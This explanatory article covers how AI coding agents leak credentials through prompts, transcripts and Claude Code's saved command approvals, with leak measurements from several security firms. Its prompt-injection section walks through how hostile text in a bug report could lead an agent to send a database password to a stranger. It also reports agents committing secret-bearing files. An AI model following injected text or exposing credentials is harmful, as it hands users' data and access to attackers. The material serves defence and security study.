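# Leaked secrets, misjudged data sensitivity and prompt injection in AI-assisted software work

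## How coding assistants handle data, secrets and instructions

A coding assistant is an AI tool that helps people write software. The simplest ones complete the line a programmer is typing. A coding agent is an assistant that reads files, runs commands and calls other services on its own to carry out a task that someone has described in a sentence or two. Both use a large language model, a program that continues a piece of text. The model's context is everything it receives for a task, including the user's instructions, files, command output and web pages.

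Three failures recur when people build software with coding assistants. Credentials end up in prompts, logs and files where they do not belong. People or tools misjudge how sensitive data is and send it to a service that should not have received it. Text written by an outsider changes what the assistant does. Programmers leaked passwords and mishandled customer data long before AI, but a coding agent combines these problems because one program reads the files, has the access permissions and takes in the outside text.

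### The path of one request

When a developer types "fix the failing database test" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program around the model first adds a good deal of its own text. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code assembles its opening instructions from 12 to 15 named sections. Some are fixed, such as the rules and the list of tools, while others change with the environment, the agent's saved notes and the services the user has connected. OpenAI's agent, Codex, also adds the text of files named AGENTS.md from the project's folders. Because these are ordinary project files, anyone who can change the repository, the shared store of a project's code and its history, can change part of what the agent receives as instructions.

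The assistant then works in a loop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents a research prototype that implements the whole loop in 18 lines of code. The program prompts the model to choose a tool, runs that tool on the developer's machine, records the output and adds it to the context for the next round. It stops when the model signals that it has finished, or after a set number of rounds. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for a request to fix failing tests: running the tests, reading the error, searching for the relevant files, reading them, editing them and running the tests again.

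Routine steps in a coding task can bring a password into the assistant's context. A database test needs a login, and an error message may print the whole connection string, including the address, user name and password. A file search may turn up a .env file, a plain text file where developers commonly keep a program's settings and passwords. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts. Anthropic says that variables defined in Claude Code's settings apply to every session and to the processes that Claude Code launches. They enter the context when a command prints them, which is a common step when a connection fails.

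*Security*, guidance from the UK's environment department (Defra), warns developers that coding assistants index the whole project directory, including .env files, and recommends an ignore file to make the assistant skip those files. Claude Code can reach beyond the project directory because it can run any command that the user could run in the terminal.

The agent runs on the developer's machine, but the model usually runs on a provider's servers. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code sends all prompts and model outputs over the network, encrypted in transit. Any password that has entered the context is sent with them. The encryption protects it from eavesdroppers but does not limit how long the provider stores it. Claude Code also writes a transcript of each session to the developer's disk. According to Anthropic's *claude directory*, the transcript includes any password that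 the agent reads from a .env file or that appears in a command's output. The transcript is unencrypted, and only the operating system's file permissions protect it.

One test run can thus leave copies in several places, and Anthropic keeps them for very different periods.

| Where the copy lies | How long it stays by default |
|---|---|
| Transcript on the developer's machine | 30 days |
| Anthropic's servers, commercial account | 30 days; no storage if the organisation has arranged "zero data retention" |
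| Anthropic's servers, consumer account | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows training on the data |
| Session sent with the feedback command | 5 years |
| Session shared after a satisfaction survey | Up to 6 months |
| Session captured for an organisation's compliance record | 6 years |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *API and data retention*. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company may keep data from commercial accounts beyond 30 days to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. When users share sessions after a survey, Anthropic removes known patterns of keys and tokens before the upload but leaves source code and file contents unchanged. A password with no recognisable pattern would presumably be uploaded. Routine telemetry contains no code or file paths.

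The agent's permission mode determines what it may do next. In manual mode the user has to approve most file edits, commands and network requests. In auto mode a second model, called the classifier, decides whether to approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch to auto mode in August, partly because users were approving 97% of the prompts they saw. Anthropic concedes that most of those prompts were probably harmless, but a person who approves nearly everything is a weak check on the rest. Anthropic also says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and the company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers use.

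The default rules are slightly inconsistent about secrets. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier blocks the agent from printing a live credential into the transcript or a file, and from sending sensitive data to outside addresses. Yet the agent may read .env, and the contents of any file it reads go into the context and the transcript. A developer can block such reads with a deny rule, which applies in every mode, and Anthropic's sample settings include deny rules for .env files and a folder of secrets. Even then, the test program still loads the password, and if the test fails and prints it, the agent receives it in the command output.

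Other agents layer their checks differently. *Harness Engineering* describes Codex as having written rules, user-defined checks and a reviewing model. Beneath these is a sandbox, in which the operating system limits file and network access regardless of what the model produces.

Agents also run unattended in continuous integration (CI) pipelines, which are sets of automated jobs that test, build and publish code, often with access to secrets. Because no one is there to approve the agent's actions, the team has to decide in advance what it may do. Claude Code's unattended runs now start in manual mode unless the team chooses otherwise, and they refuse any tool call that needs approval and hasn't received it through a rule or another program.

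### Why a secret works for anyone, and why deleting it is not enough

A secret, or credential, is a password, API key, token or private key that grants access to whoever holds it. An API key is a string that one program sends to another to gain access. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for a widespread type of secret called the bearer token, defines it as a token that any holder can use exactly as any other holder can, without proving who they are. The server checks only the string, so it cannot distinguish the developer from a stranger who found the string in a log.

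The standard also advises against putting tokens in web addresses, because the addresses are likely to end up in a log. The same caution applies to prompts and command output. A leaked token can do less harm if it expires, after an hour in the standard's example, and if it has a scope, which is a list of what it permits. The passwords and keys that developers leave in configuration files often have no expiry date and permit far more than the program needs.

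Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, keeps earlier versions of every file, so deleting a leaked secret from the current version leaves it in older ones. A team can rewrite the history to remove it, but GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains that the secret can survive in colleagues' copies of the repository, copies under other accounts, cached pages and pull requests (proposals to merge a change). A colleague with an old copy can also put the secret back by accident with two routine commands. Someone who compares an old copy with the rewritten history can see where to look for what the team removed.

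GitHub tells developers to start by rotating a leaked credential, which means revoking it and issuing a new one. That may be the only fix they need, since every copy of the old credential stops working at once, including those in transcripts and on a provider's servers. Secret scanning, which automatically searches code, files or messages for credentials, helps a team find the ones it needs to rotate. Other kinds of sensitive data have no such remedy. A company cannot revoke a customer's home address, so it has to decide beforehand where the address may go.

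### Data classification

Data classification sorts information into levels of sensitivity, each with rules on where it may go. GitLab, whose platform other companies use to store and build their code, publishes its own scheme. It has four levels:

- RED is the most sensitive and includes whatever customers keep in private projects. In the gravest case, exposure could put GitLab out of business.
- ORANGE covers personal data, intellectual property, unpublished financial figures and customer contracts.
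- YELLOW is for ordinary internal material, such as company communications and vendor contracts.
- GREEN is public.

The scheme is harder to apply to material that developers handle every day, such as source code. A company's unpublished code would be ORANGE because it is intellectual property, published code would be GREEN, and code that a customer stores in a private project is RED, but all three look alike on screen.

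Logs are riskier because they record whatever passed through the program. GitLab's *Handling data as a Support Engineer* treats them as potentially RED and forbids staff to move data to a system with a lower classification. The workplace chat service Slack is cleared only for the lower ORANGE level, and the guidance warns that staff may be tempted to paste logs into it during an emergency.

Test data is often copied from real customer records. GitLab's rules classify a dataset as at least ORANGE if it contains any personal data, even if most of the dataset is public. Records taken from what customers uploaded to private projects are RED, even if the file is renamed "test".

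The name of a configuration file doesn't show how sensitive it is. GitLab gives a credential the highest classification of the data it protects, so a developer has to know what a password opens to classify the file correctly. A .env file with the password to a database of made-up data on a laptop may be close to harmless, but a file with the same name and layout is RED if it holds the password to the live customer database.

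GitLab also classifies a system by the most sensitive data in it. By that logic, if the agent reads one RED log, the coding session and its transcript become RED. RED data may not leave an approved source without consent from the privacy and security teams, and any vendor that processes it must first pass a legal and factual review. GitLab's acceptable use policy applies the standard to outside services too, so an AI provider would need the same clearance as any other supplier.

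Software can enforce such rules only if it can recognise the data. A sensitivity label helps by recording a document or message's classification. Data loss prevention (DLP) software, which detects or blocks sensitive data leaving an approved place, can act on the label or search for patterns typical of sensitive data. GitLab encourages labels but does not require them. If a file has no label, the developer has to judge its sensitivity while focused mostly on getting the test to pass.

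### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions even though it came from someone with no authority to give them. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model was asked to read, such as a web page or a bug report. The user is usually the victim of prompt injection, unlike in jailbreaking, where users try to get around the model's own restrictions.

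The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language for database commands. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor can type a piece of SQL and make the database carry it out. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's input so that the database never executes the input.

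Language models have no enforced boundary between instructions and data. A coding assistant joins the developer's rules, the user's request and any files or web pages it reads into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can mark which parts are data and train the model to give priority to their own instructions. These measures make a successful injection less likely, but they do not guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the data.

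The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) addressed this difference in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect a cure. Willison and the NCSC agree on the mechanism but disagree about the name, which Willison thinks marks a shared underlying flaw and the NCSC thinks suggests a shared solution. The NCSC is slightly inconsistent about the prognosis, saying in one place that there is a "good chance" nobody will ever properly fix prompt injection and in another that the risk cannot be mitigated. In either case, the practical advice is to plan for some attacks to succeed.

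David C prefers an older concept, the confused deputy, which is a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but a language model is "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that an attacker who controls the text may be able to use every tool the model can call, and should restrict those tools with conventional software that does not depend on a model's judgement. One rule of thumb in the post is that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. David C puts little faith in filters for suspicious phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly. He suggests that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

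### The lethal trifecta

According to Willison's article of June 2025, a prompt injection can lead to data theft only when the same agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

The agent repairing the database test may well have all three. It can read the source code and the .env file. It encounters untrusted text if it opens a bug report from a stranger, the documentation of a downloaded package or a web page about the error. It can send data out by making a web request or pushing code to a public repository. Willison is especially wary of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect an assistant to outside tools and data, because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources. Users may add tools that are each reasonable alone without noticing that together they give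 the assistant all three.

Willison's remedy is to remove one of the three, and the route by which data leaves is generally the easiest to close. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection on his website, he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode in June 2026 because it limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules. Injected text can still reach the model and distort its answer, but stolen data has fewer ways to leave. He was more reserved about Claude Code's auto mode that August. He accepted that it is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results against prompt injection.

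The trifecta describes data theft, but an injection can also do other kinds of harm. An agent that can delete files or publish a release can cause damage without access to private data. The NCSC asks more broadly what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, which covers those cases too.

The damage from a prompt injection depends heavily on whether secrets are exposed and data sensitivity is misjudged. Suppose a developer copied the live database's password into a test configuration file months ago, thinking the file was harmless. The coding agent can now read that password, and an instruction injected through a bug report can make the agent send it to a stranger, who then has access to the customer records until someone changes the password. If the file had contained only the password to an empty test database, the same injection would have yielded almost nothing. The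 security principle of least privilege is to give a person or program only the access its task needs. Willison applied it to coding agents in November 2025, when he advised developers to tie any credentials an agent can see to non-production accounts with strict spending limits.

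## Credentials saved in Claude Code's list of approved commands

A password can also leave a developer's machine without an attacker or injected text. Suppose the agent that is repairing the database test is in manual mode and needs to check whether the database is up. The database requires a login, so the agent proposes a command that contains the password. The developer sees a harmless connection check and chooses "Yes, and don't ask again".

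That choice saves a permission rule in the project's `.claude/settings.local.json` file. Blanco (2026), in *Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto*, explains that for some commands Claude Code saves a pattern, such as one that matches every command beginning with the same two words. For others, it saves the exact command, including any password it contains, in plain text.

Secrets accumulate in the list of approved commands because developers have little reason to open the file. In *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026), a developer describes opening the settings for a routine clean-up and finding 37 credentials in approved commands. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries*, typing a key into a terminal command used to be fairly safe because developers rarely publish their command history. Claude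 Code keeps its record in the project folder, which developers routinely publish.

### How the file gets out

One way these credentials can leak is through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript programmers download each other's packages. npm builds a package from the contents of the project folder. According to Lakera, an AI security company, a developer who lists the files to include is safe as long as the .claude folder is not on the list. If the developer lists files to exclude instead, the folder has to be on that list, and npm gives no warning if it is left off.

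The other route is git. Claude Code does try to keep the file out of repositories. When it first writes the file in one, it adds an entry to the user's global ignore list, and git on that computer then skips the file in every project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, lists three cases in which this fails:

- The developer turns the folder into a git repository only later.
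- Someone copies the project to another machine, where the global list has no such entry.
- The file is already in the repository. Git then disregards the ignore rule, and every new approval goes into a file that git tracks.

Claude Code does not add the file to the project's own ignore list, which would be copied along with the project. The global list also doesn't keep the file out of npm packages, because npm uses its own rules to choose which files to include.

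### Lakera's scan of npm packages

In April 2026, after Kirill Efimov reported on LinkedIn that Claude Code settings files were turning up in published npm packages, Lakera measured how often this happened. Its program followed npm's public feed of changes, downloaded each new or updated package and saved the settings file if there was one. Of about 46,500 packages, 428 contained the file. Lakera found credentials in 33 files from 30 packages.

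Lakera reports that roughly one in 13 of the published settings files held a credential. It divided 33 files by 428 packages; counting packages in both figures gives one in 14. This rate is useful to a developer who has just found the file in a released package and wants to know how likely it is to contain a credential. Of all 46,500 packages Lakera watched, 30 leaked a credential this way, or about one in 1,550. Neither rate measures the risk of using Claude Code, because Lakera could not know how many of the 46,500 packages came from people who use it.

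The low overall rate is not very reassuring, because an attacker doesn't need to pick packages at random. Anyone can follow the same feed and look for the same file. TechTalks knew of no public case of automated exploitation. Steve Guiguere of the security company Check Point told the site that if researchers can find the credentials in a repeatable way, attackers probably will too. Check Point did the research, according to SecurityBrief's *Claude Code can leak secrets in public npm packages* (2026), so he is not a neutral source, but his inference is sound.

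The files contained several kinds of credential:

- tokens for publishing packages on npm, and complete npm logins with user name, password and email address
- personal access tokens for GitHub
- tokens that give full control of a bot on the messaging service Telegram
- bearer tokens for the live systems of other services
- tokens for Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models
- email and password pairs for test accounts on a developer's own machine

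Lakera does not say how many there were of each, though they differ in how much harm they could do. An npm publishing token could let its holder release a new version of the package to everyone who installs it, while a test login for a laptop may be worthless to a stranger. TechTalks calls all the credentials "live", but Lakera does not claim to have tested them.

A developer who notices the mistake cannot recall the package. Marking a version as deprecated stops npm from installing it by default, but the archive and the copies cached on other machines remain available. Lakera therefore advises treating a credential as compromised from the moment it is published.

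### Apiiro's search of GitHub

The security company Apiiro examined the git route on a larger scale by searching public code on GitHub between 1 and 3 November 2026, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). Apiiro counted a value as a real secret if it had the format of a known provider's keys or appeared with the address of a public server. Blanco adds that an automated AI reviewer confirmed each candidate, so the totals depend partly on that reviewer's accuracy.

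| Where Apiiro looked | What it found |
|---|---|
| 104,185 current copies of the local settings file | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 copies |
| Older versions of the file in git history | 734 more secrets, in 509 repositories |
| 76,011 copies of the settings file that teams share | Secrets in 298 copies |
| All of these, plus stored chat transcripts and similar files | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories |

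Some press reports confuse the number of files with the number of secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) counts 1,122 secrets in the local file and another 1,160 elsewhere. The second number is right, but 1,122 is the number of files, which held 1,379 secrets.

Apiiro sells security products. It did not test any of the credentials, so some may have expired. One organisation it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

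About one in 93 of the current copies contained a secret, a much lower rate than Lakera's one in 13. Apiiro's definition of a secret was stricter and would have left out many of the local test logins that Lakera counted. GitHub also blocks many uploads that contain a recognisable key. People who publish packages may approve more commands with tokens in them. The two scans are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

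The secrets seem to accumulate with use. Cornelißen reports that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days.

Of the 1,379 secrets in current copies, 501 open a database directly. Apiiro's most serious examples include a database vendor's own administrator key and the owner password of a database of medical records. GitLab's rule is that a credential takes the classification of the data it protects, so a settings file containing the medical database password would belong at or near the top of the scale. Whoever committed the file probably thought of it as tool configuration or didn't think about it.

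Chat transcripts are a separate problem because they include command output, which can contain passwords that never appeared in an approved command. Of the 1,160 secrets found outside the current local files, 734 came from git history and the other 426 came from transcripts, shared settings and similar files. Claude Code keeps its transcripts in the user's home folder, according to *Claude Code Stores Sensitive Data in Plaintext Session Files*, so an ordinary commit would not include them. They presumably reach a repository when a developer or an add-on saves a session next to the code. Cornelißen advises teams to also check the folders of other coding assistants and the memory and handover files that agents write.

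### Why scanners missed a fifth of the files

Apiiro ran two widely used open-source secret scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, over the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Both missed 215 files, or 19%. A team that used only one of these scanners would have missed nearly half of the files.

The scanners work best on keys with a recognisable format, typically a fixed prefix followed by a random string. A password that a person made up has no such format, so in a saved command it looks like any other word.

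*GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026), by Truffle Security, the maker of TruffleHog, reports a similar gap across GitHub as a whole. The company's researchers scanned a snapshot of 224 million public repositories and, unlike Apiiro, tested the credentials they found. In July 2026, 543,699 still worked. GitHub's push protection, which blocks uploads containing known kinds of secret, had roughly halved the rate at which those kinds reached public code, but 51.8% of the working credentials were of a kind it does not recognise.

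A scanner may never check the file if it leaks through npm. Many teams scan their repositories, which don't include files that git ignores, but npm can still pack such a file from the developer's folder.

### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, responded on the forum Hacker News on 7 November. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reproduces the comment. Cherny acknowledged that Claude Code had never removed secrets from saved commands and said the team was looking into prevention. He also argued that the file is meant to stay local and that Claude Code makes git ignore it, so in these cases people must have "manually created and checked in" the files.

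That last claim is hard to reconcile with how the global ignore list fails. Apiiro also traced the history of 1,105 repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit naming Claude as co-author had changed the file. Apiiro takes this to mean that Claude often commits the file itself. The co-author line suggests that the agent often helped make the commit, but it doesn't show whether the user had asked it to commit the file. According to Cornelißen, Claude Code's instructions for making commits warn against including .env files and a common credentials file, but do not mention Claude Code's own settings file.

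Cherny recommended auto mode instead, calling permission rules "old hat". Auto mode asks for approval less often, so it should create fewer rules. When a reader pointed out that it still sometimes asks about a sensitive command, which the user can then save, Cherny replied "good catch". Teams that run Claude Code unattended in manual mode still depend on rules. Apiiro's figures provide little evidence of how well auto mode prevents the leak, because at least half of the files went public before April 2026 and Anthropic made auto mode the default only in August.

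Anthropic had received earlier warnings. A user filed a bug report in August 2025, and a bot closed it in January 2026 after 60 days without activity. Three more reports followed, and Apiiro says Anthropic replied to none of the four. ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026) described the problem in February, two months before Lakera's scan. Cherny now plans to prototype a basic secret scan inside Claude Code and a way for auto mode to catch commands that contain credentials, but he gave no release date.

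### Who can stop the leak

The simplest fix would be to exclude the file by default, and Anthropic is best placed to do it. Claude Code could add its folder to the project's git and npm ignore lists when it creates the file. It could also store approvals outside the project. Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code wrote full approved commands to a project file by default, so coding agents evidently don't need to do this. npm could also leave such folders out of packages unless the developer asks for them.

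For now, users have to add the folder to both ignore lists in each project, and companies can put those lines in their project templates. Guiguere expects users and companies to keep doing this work, with tools that are "securable, but not necessarily secure by default". Excluding the folder would have prevented nearly all of Lakera's cases and many of Apiiro's, but it would not have helped with the 298 shared settings files, because teams commit those on purpose.

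Redacting the password when the user saves the approval would protect the shared files as well, and would keep the password out of the copy on the developer's disk, where malware could find it. Only Anthropic can build this into Claude Code. This is difficult because the software has to recognise the password, which the scanners did not do reliably, and the redacted rule still has to match the command next time.

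Users can keep a password out of the saved rule by storing it in an environment variable and having the command refer to the variable by name. Approving a pattern instead of an exact command also avoids saving the password, but it permits more commands. For example, a rule that covers every use of a database program would let the agent delete tables as well as check the connection.

The user or, better, the company's CI pipeline should check the package before publication. TechTalks recommends making a build fail if the package contains a .claude folder or anything similar. This check needs only the folder's name, so it would also stop files like the 215 that both scanners missed. npm can also show developers what a package will contain before they publish it.

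Once a secret is public, the only remaining protection is to rotate it, which only the credential's owner can arrange. Apiiro, like GitHub, advises rotating credentials before cleaning up. It also advises searching the file's history for every credential it has ever held. Apiiro found 211 copies of 74 affected repositories under other accounts that still contained the same secrets.

However, owners often don't rotate exposed credentials. The median working credential in Truffle Security's study had been public for 784 days. Developers who don't know that the settings file contains passwords have no reason to replace them, so someone has to notify these developers. Apiiro notified the owners on 2 and 3 November. When it had no private way to reach an owner, it posted a public request in the repository to rotate the secret, which also alerted other readers that the repository contained one.

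## GitGuardian's count of secrets in AI-assisted commits

The settings file is one of many places where secrets reach public code. The most widely quoted measurement is *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanners. The report counted 28.65 million new secrets in commits (sets of changes saved to a project's history) to public GitHub repositories in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the rate of public commits overall.

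GitGuardian published a leak rate for only one assistant, but its press release applied that last finding to "AI-assisted code" in general. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) did the same in its headline.

### How GitGuardian counts

GitGuardian searches new public commits for secrets. A little over half of the secrets it found in 2025 were "specific", meaning they had the known format of a particular provider's keys. The rest were "generic", such as a password someone made up. GitGuardian uses machine learning to judge these partly from the surrounding code.

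Another model then discards strings that only look like secrets. In internal tests, GitGuardian measured this filter's precision at about 99%, and the company accepts that the filter also removes some borderline cases, such as test credentials. GitGuardian also excludes repositories with abnormally high leak rates.

GitGuardian upgraded the filter for this edition and reran it on data going back to 2021, which changed the earlier totals. The count for 2024 fell from 23,770,171 secrets to about 21 million. Measured against the old total, the rise in 2025 would be 21% instead of 34%. The new total is the fairer comparison because both years went through the same filter, but the difference shows how much the result depends on the filter. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) aptly calls GitGuardian's figure "a vendor measurement, not a census". GitHub reported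 39 million leaks for 2024, nearly twice GitGuardian's total.

The 28.65 million secrets are also not all working credentials. A program can test a secret by presenting it to the service that issued it and checking whether the service accepts it. GitGuardian requires a secret to pass this test only where its detectors are prone to false alarms, and counts keys with a distinctive format without testing them. It cannot test 46% of the secrets it rates as critical. It considers about 10% of working secrets fairly harmless, for example because they give access only to a test environment.

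GitGuardian counts a commit as AI-assisted if an AI tool made it under its own GitHub account, or if a person made it and the message has a "Co-Authored-By" line with an AI tool's email address. The figures for Claude Code are based on that co-author line.

### Problems with the 3.2% figure

According to GitGuardian, 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked a secret in 2025, against 1.5% of all public commits. The 1.5% is probably the number of secrets per hundred commits, since dividing 28.65 million secrets by the year's 1.94 billion commits gives 1.48%. Some commits contain several secrets, so the share of commits with at least one would be lower.

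The 3.2% is hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's monthly figures for Claude Code, which peak in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%. A yearly average cannot be higher than the highest month. It should in fact be well below the peak, because the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000 by December, and that month contributed about a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits. GitGuardian does not explain the discrepancy. In its totals, Claude Code accounted for 0.4% of commits and 0.9% of leaks, which suggests that Claude Code commits leaked secrets at about twice the overall rate, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

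The December rate matters more for anyone using these figures today, because by the end of the period GitGuardian measured, AI-assisted commits leaked secrets at about the same rate as commits by people alone. GitGuardian associates the improvement with Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but the rate had been falling since August, so the new model can't explain the start of the decline.

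### Does Claude Code cause the extra leaks?

Commit size could account for much of the difference. If the number of secrets per line were the same, a commit twice as long would leak twice as many. From April, Claude Code's commits averaged about twice as many lines as human ones. GitGuardian says the sizes had evened out by the end of the year, as the leak rates had, although elsewhere it calls Claude Code's commits "consistently larger". It does not give a rate per line, an obvious way to check whether size explains the difference.

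Independent data confirm that commit size matters. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established repositories. The median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines, compared with 21 for the median human commit from the same period. The researchers removed the agents' names and trained a program to tell the two kinds of commit apart. On commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, it scored 0.543 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The test measured style rather than secrets, but the result suggests that much of the difference between Claude Code's commits and human ones is length.

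*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the code added in pull requests by five coding agents and by human developers for patterns typical of credentials. These appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones. The rate for Claude Code was 3.3%, but its pull requests were also far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people. Only 241 of them were suitable for analysis, so the 3.3% represents about eight pull requests, too few to establish a difference from the human rate.

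Kraishan's results may not carry over to ordinary commits. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found that Claude Code was the largest agent by commits in their latest data but nearly absent from pull requests, while OpenAI's Codex showed the reverse pattern. A study that looked only at pull requests would miss 79% of the projects where they detected Claude Code through commits. Kraishan's pooled figure for agents mostly reflects Codex, whereas GitGuardian's rate covers only Claude Code.

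The kind of project probably matters too. A new application needs a credential for each service it connects to, such as a database or a payment service, while a correction to an old program's documentation needs none. If developers use Claude Code more for new applications, its commits will contain more secrets even if it handles them no worse than a person would. GitGuardian points out that AI makes it easier to start projects and connect services, and that people often paste in credentials while doing so.

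According to GitGuardian, 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. GitGuardian suggests in its press release that inexperienced developers may ignore an assistant's warnings or ask it to include a secret. This is plausible, but GitGuardian doesn't compare the leak rates of beginners and experienced developers, with or without AI.

Users can also change or remove the co-author line. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which language models wrote all the code, but only 28.4% of the 2,778 commits showed any sign of an agent. GitGuardian would count unmarked commits like the rest as human.

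Such mistakes would not change the human rate much. If one in twenty commits counted as human were really an agent's, and those leaked at twice the human rate, the measured human rate would be only 5% too high. A greater concern is that people who leave the line in may differ from people who remove it. Professional teams may have both rules about labelling commits and better habits with passwords, so the marked commits could overrepresent careless users. But careful developers may also leave the line in to be open about using AI. The data don't show which effect is stronger.

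GitGuardian sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, so it has a commercial interest in alarming figures. But it cut its total for 2024 by about a tenth and published the months in which Claude Code's rate fell to the human level. Its summary also warns readers not to treat the gap as "a simple tool failure". The data support that caution, because they show that commits marked as Claude Code's contained more secrets for much of 2025, but not that the same people would have leaked fewer without it.

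### A study that could separate the causes

Kraishan's design is a good starting point because it compares agents and people in the same repositories during the same months. A stronger study would also match commits by added lines, file type, age of the project and the developer's experience. It would count only credentials that worked when the developer committed them. It would identify the agent's commits from the agent's logs, and compare each developer's leak rate before and after they started using the agent.

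Comparing equal amounts of code is the way to test whether Claude Code's code is riskier line by line. A company that wants to know how many more leaks to expect should not adjust for the amount of code, because producing more code is part of what the agent does.

Developers choose when to use an agent, and even a well-matched comparison can't fully account for that choice. Researchers could remove its effect with an experiment in which they give developers the same task, such as connecting an application to a database, and decide at random who may use an agent. If the agent group committed more secrets per finished application, access to the agent would be the cause. Researchers could then check the session transcripts to see whether the agent wrote the database password into the file or the developer pasted it in.

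### More code and more credentials

The number of leaked secrets rose by 34% in 2025, but public commits rose by 43%, so the rate fell slightly, from nearly 16 secrets per 1,000 commits to just under 15. The record total mostly reflects the growth in code, but it still gives attackers more credentials to exploit.

Truffle Security scanned public repositories and tested the credentials it found in July 2026, when owners had had several more years to revoke the older ones. It found 9.54 working credentials per million files last changed in 2022, and 11.62 per million files last changed in the first seven months of 2025. This seems to show the opposite trend, but the rate for recent files would probably be higher even if developers had leaked credentials at a constant rate.

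Secrets for AI services grew much faster than the total, by 81% to 1,275,105, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The AI-service count reflects what developers build, so it can include a DeepSeek key leaked by a programmer who writes every line by hand. GitGuardian also added many detectors for AI services during the year, so part of the increase may come from recognising keys it previously classified as generic.

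MCP configuration files list the outside tools that an AI assistant can use and often contain the credentials for them. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked when it found them. The real share may be higher, because many secrets can't be tested. Of the working secrets, 19.2% were Google API keys and 14%, or about 300, were logins for PostgreSQL databases.

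GitGuardian blames the setup guides, many of which tell users to put the key straight into the file. People copy the example, replace the placeholder with a real key and commit the result. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes a similar leak on mcp.so, a public directory of MCP servers (the programs that provide the tools). The site let developers submit sample configurations, and one contained a real GitHub token.

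Better guides would have prevented many of these leaks. The file can refer to an environment variable, which a secrets manager (software that stores credentials centrally) fills in when the program starts. Developers can also exclude the file from git, as they can with Claude Code's list of approved commands.

### Why leaked secrets keep working

GitGuardian retested the secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and 64% in January 2026. Among secrets from 2025, 77% still worked. The 2022 and 2025 secrets are different groups, but the figures suggest that owners who revoke a secret mostly do so within the first year or so.

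Developers often fail to revoke leaked secrets even after being told about them. For Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live*, researchers found about 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, two alternatives to GitHub, and reported them to users and providers. Six months later, 80.9% of the secrets still worked, and 63.7% of developers had done nothing. The most common attempted repair was to replace the secret in the current version of the file, and a few developers deleted the repository or made it private, but neither step revokes the secret.

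Rotating a credential is often hard because it is used in many places. A malware campaign called Shai-Hulud 2 stole credentials from thousands of machines in late 2025, and GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of them. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. A team that revokes a key has to update every program that depends on it, and any program it overlooks may stop working. GitGuardian says this is why many teams choose to do nothing.

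The company that issued a leaked key can act faster than the key's owner. GitHub forwards some kinds of leaked keys to the companies that issued them, but does not require those companies to revoke them. Truffle Security found that keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, were about four times as likely to be revoked on GitHub as on GitLab and Bitbucket.

### What scanning and short-lived credentials would change

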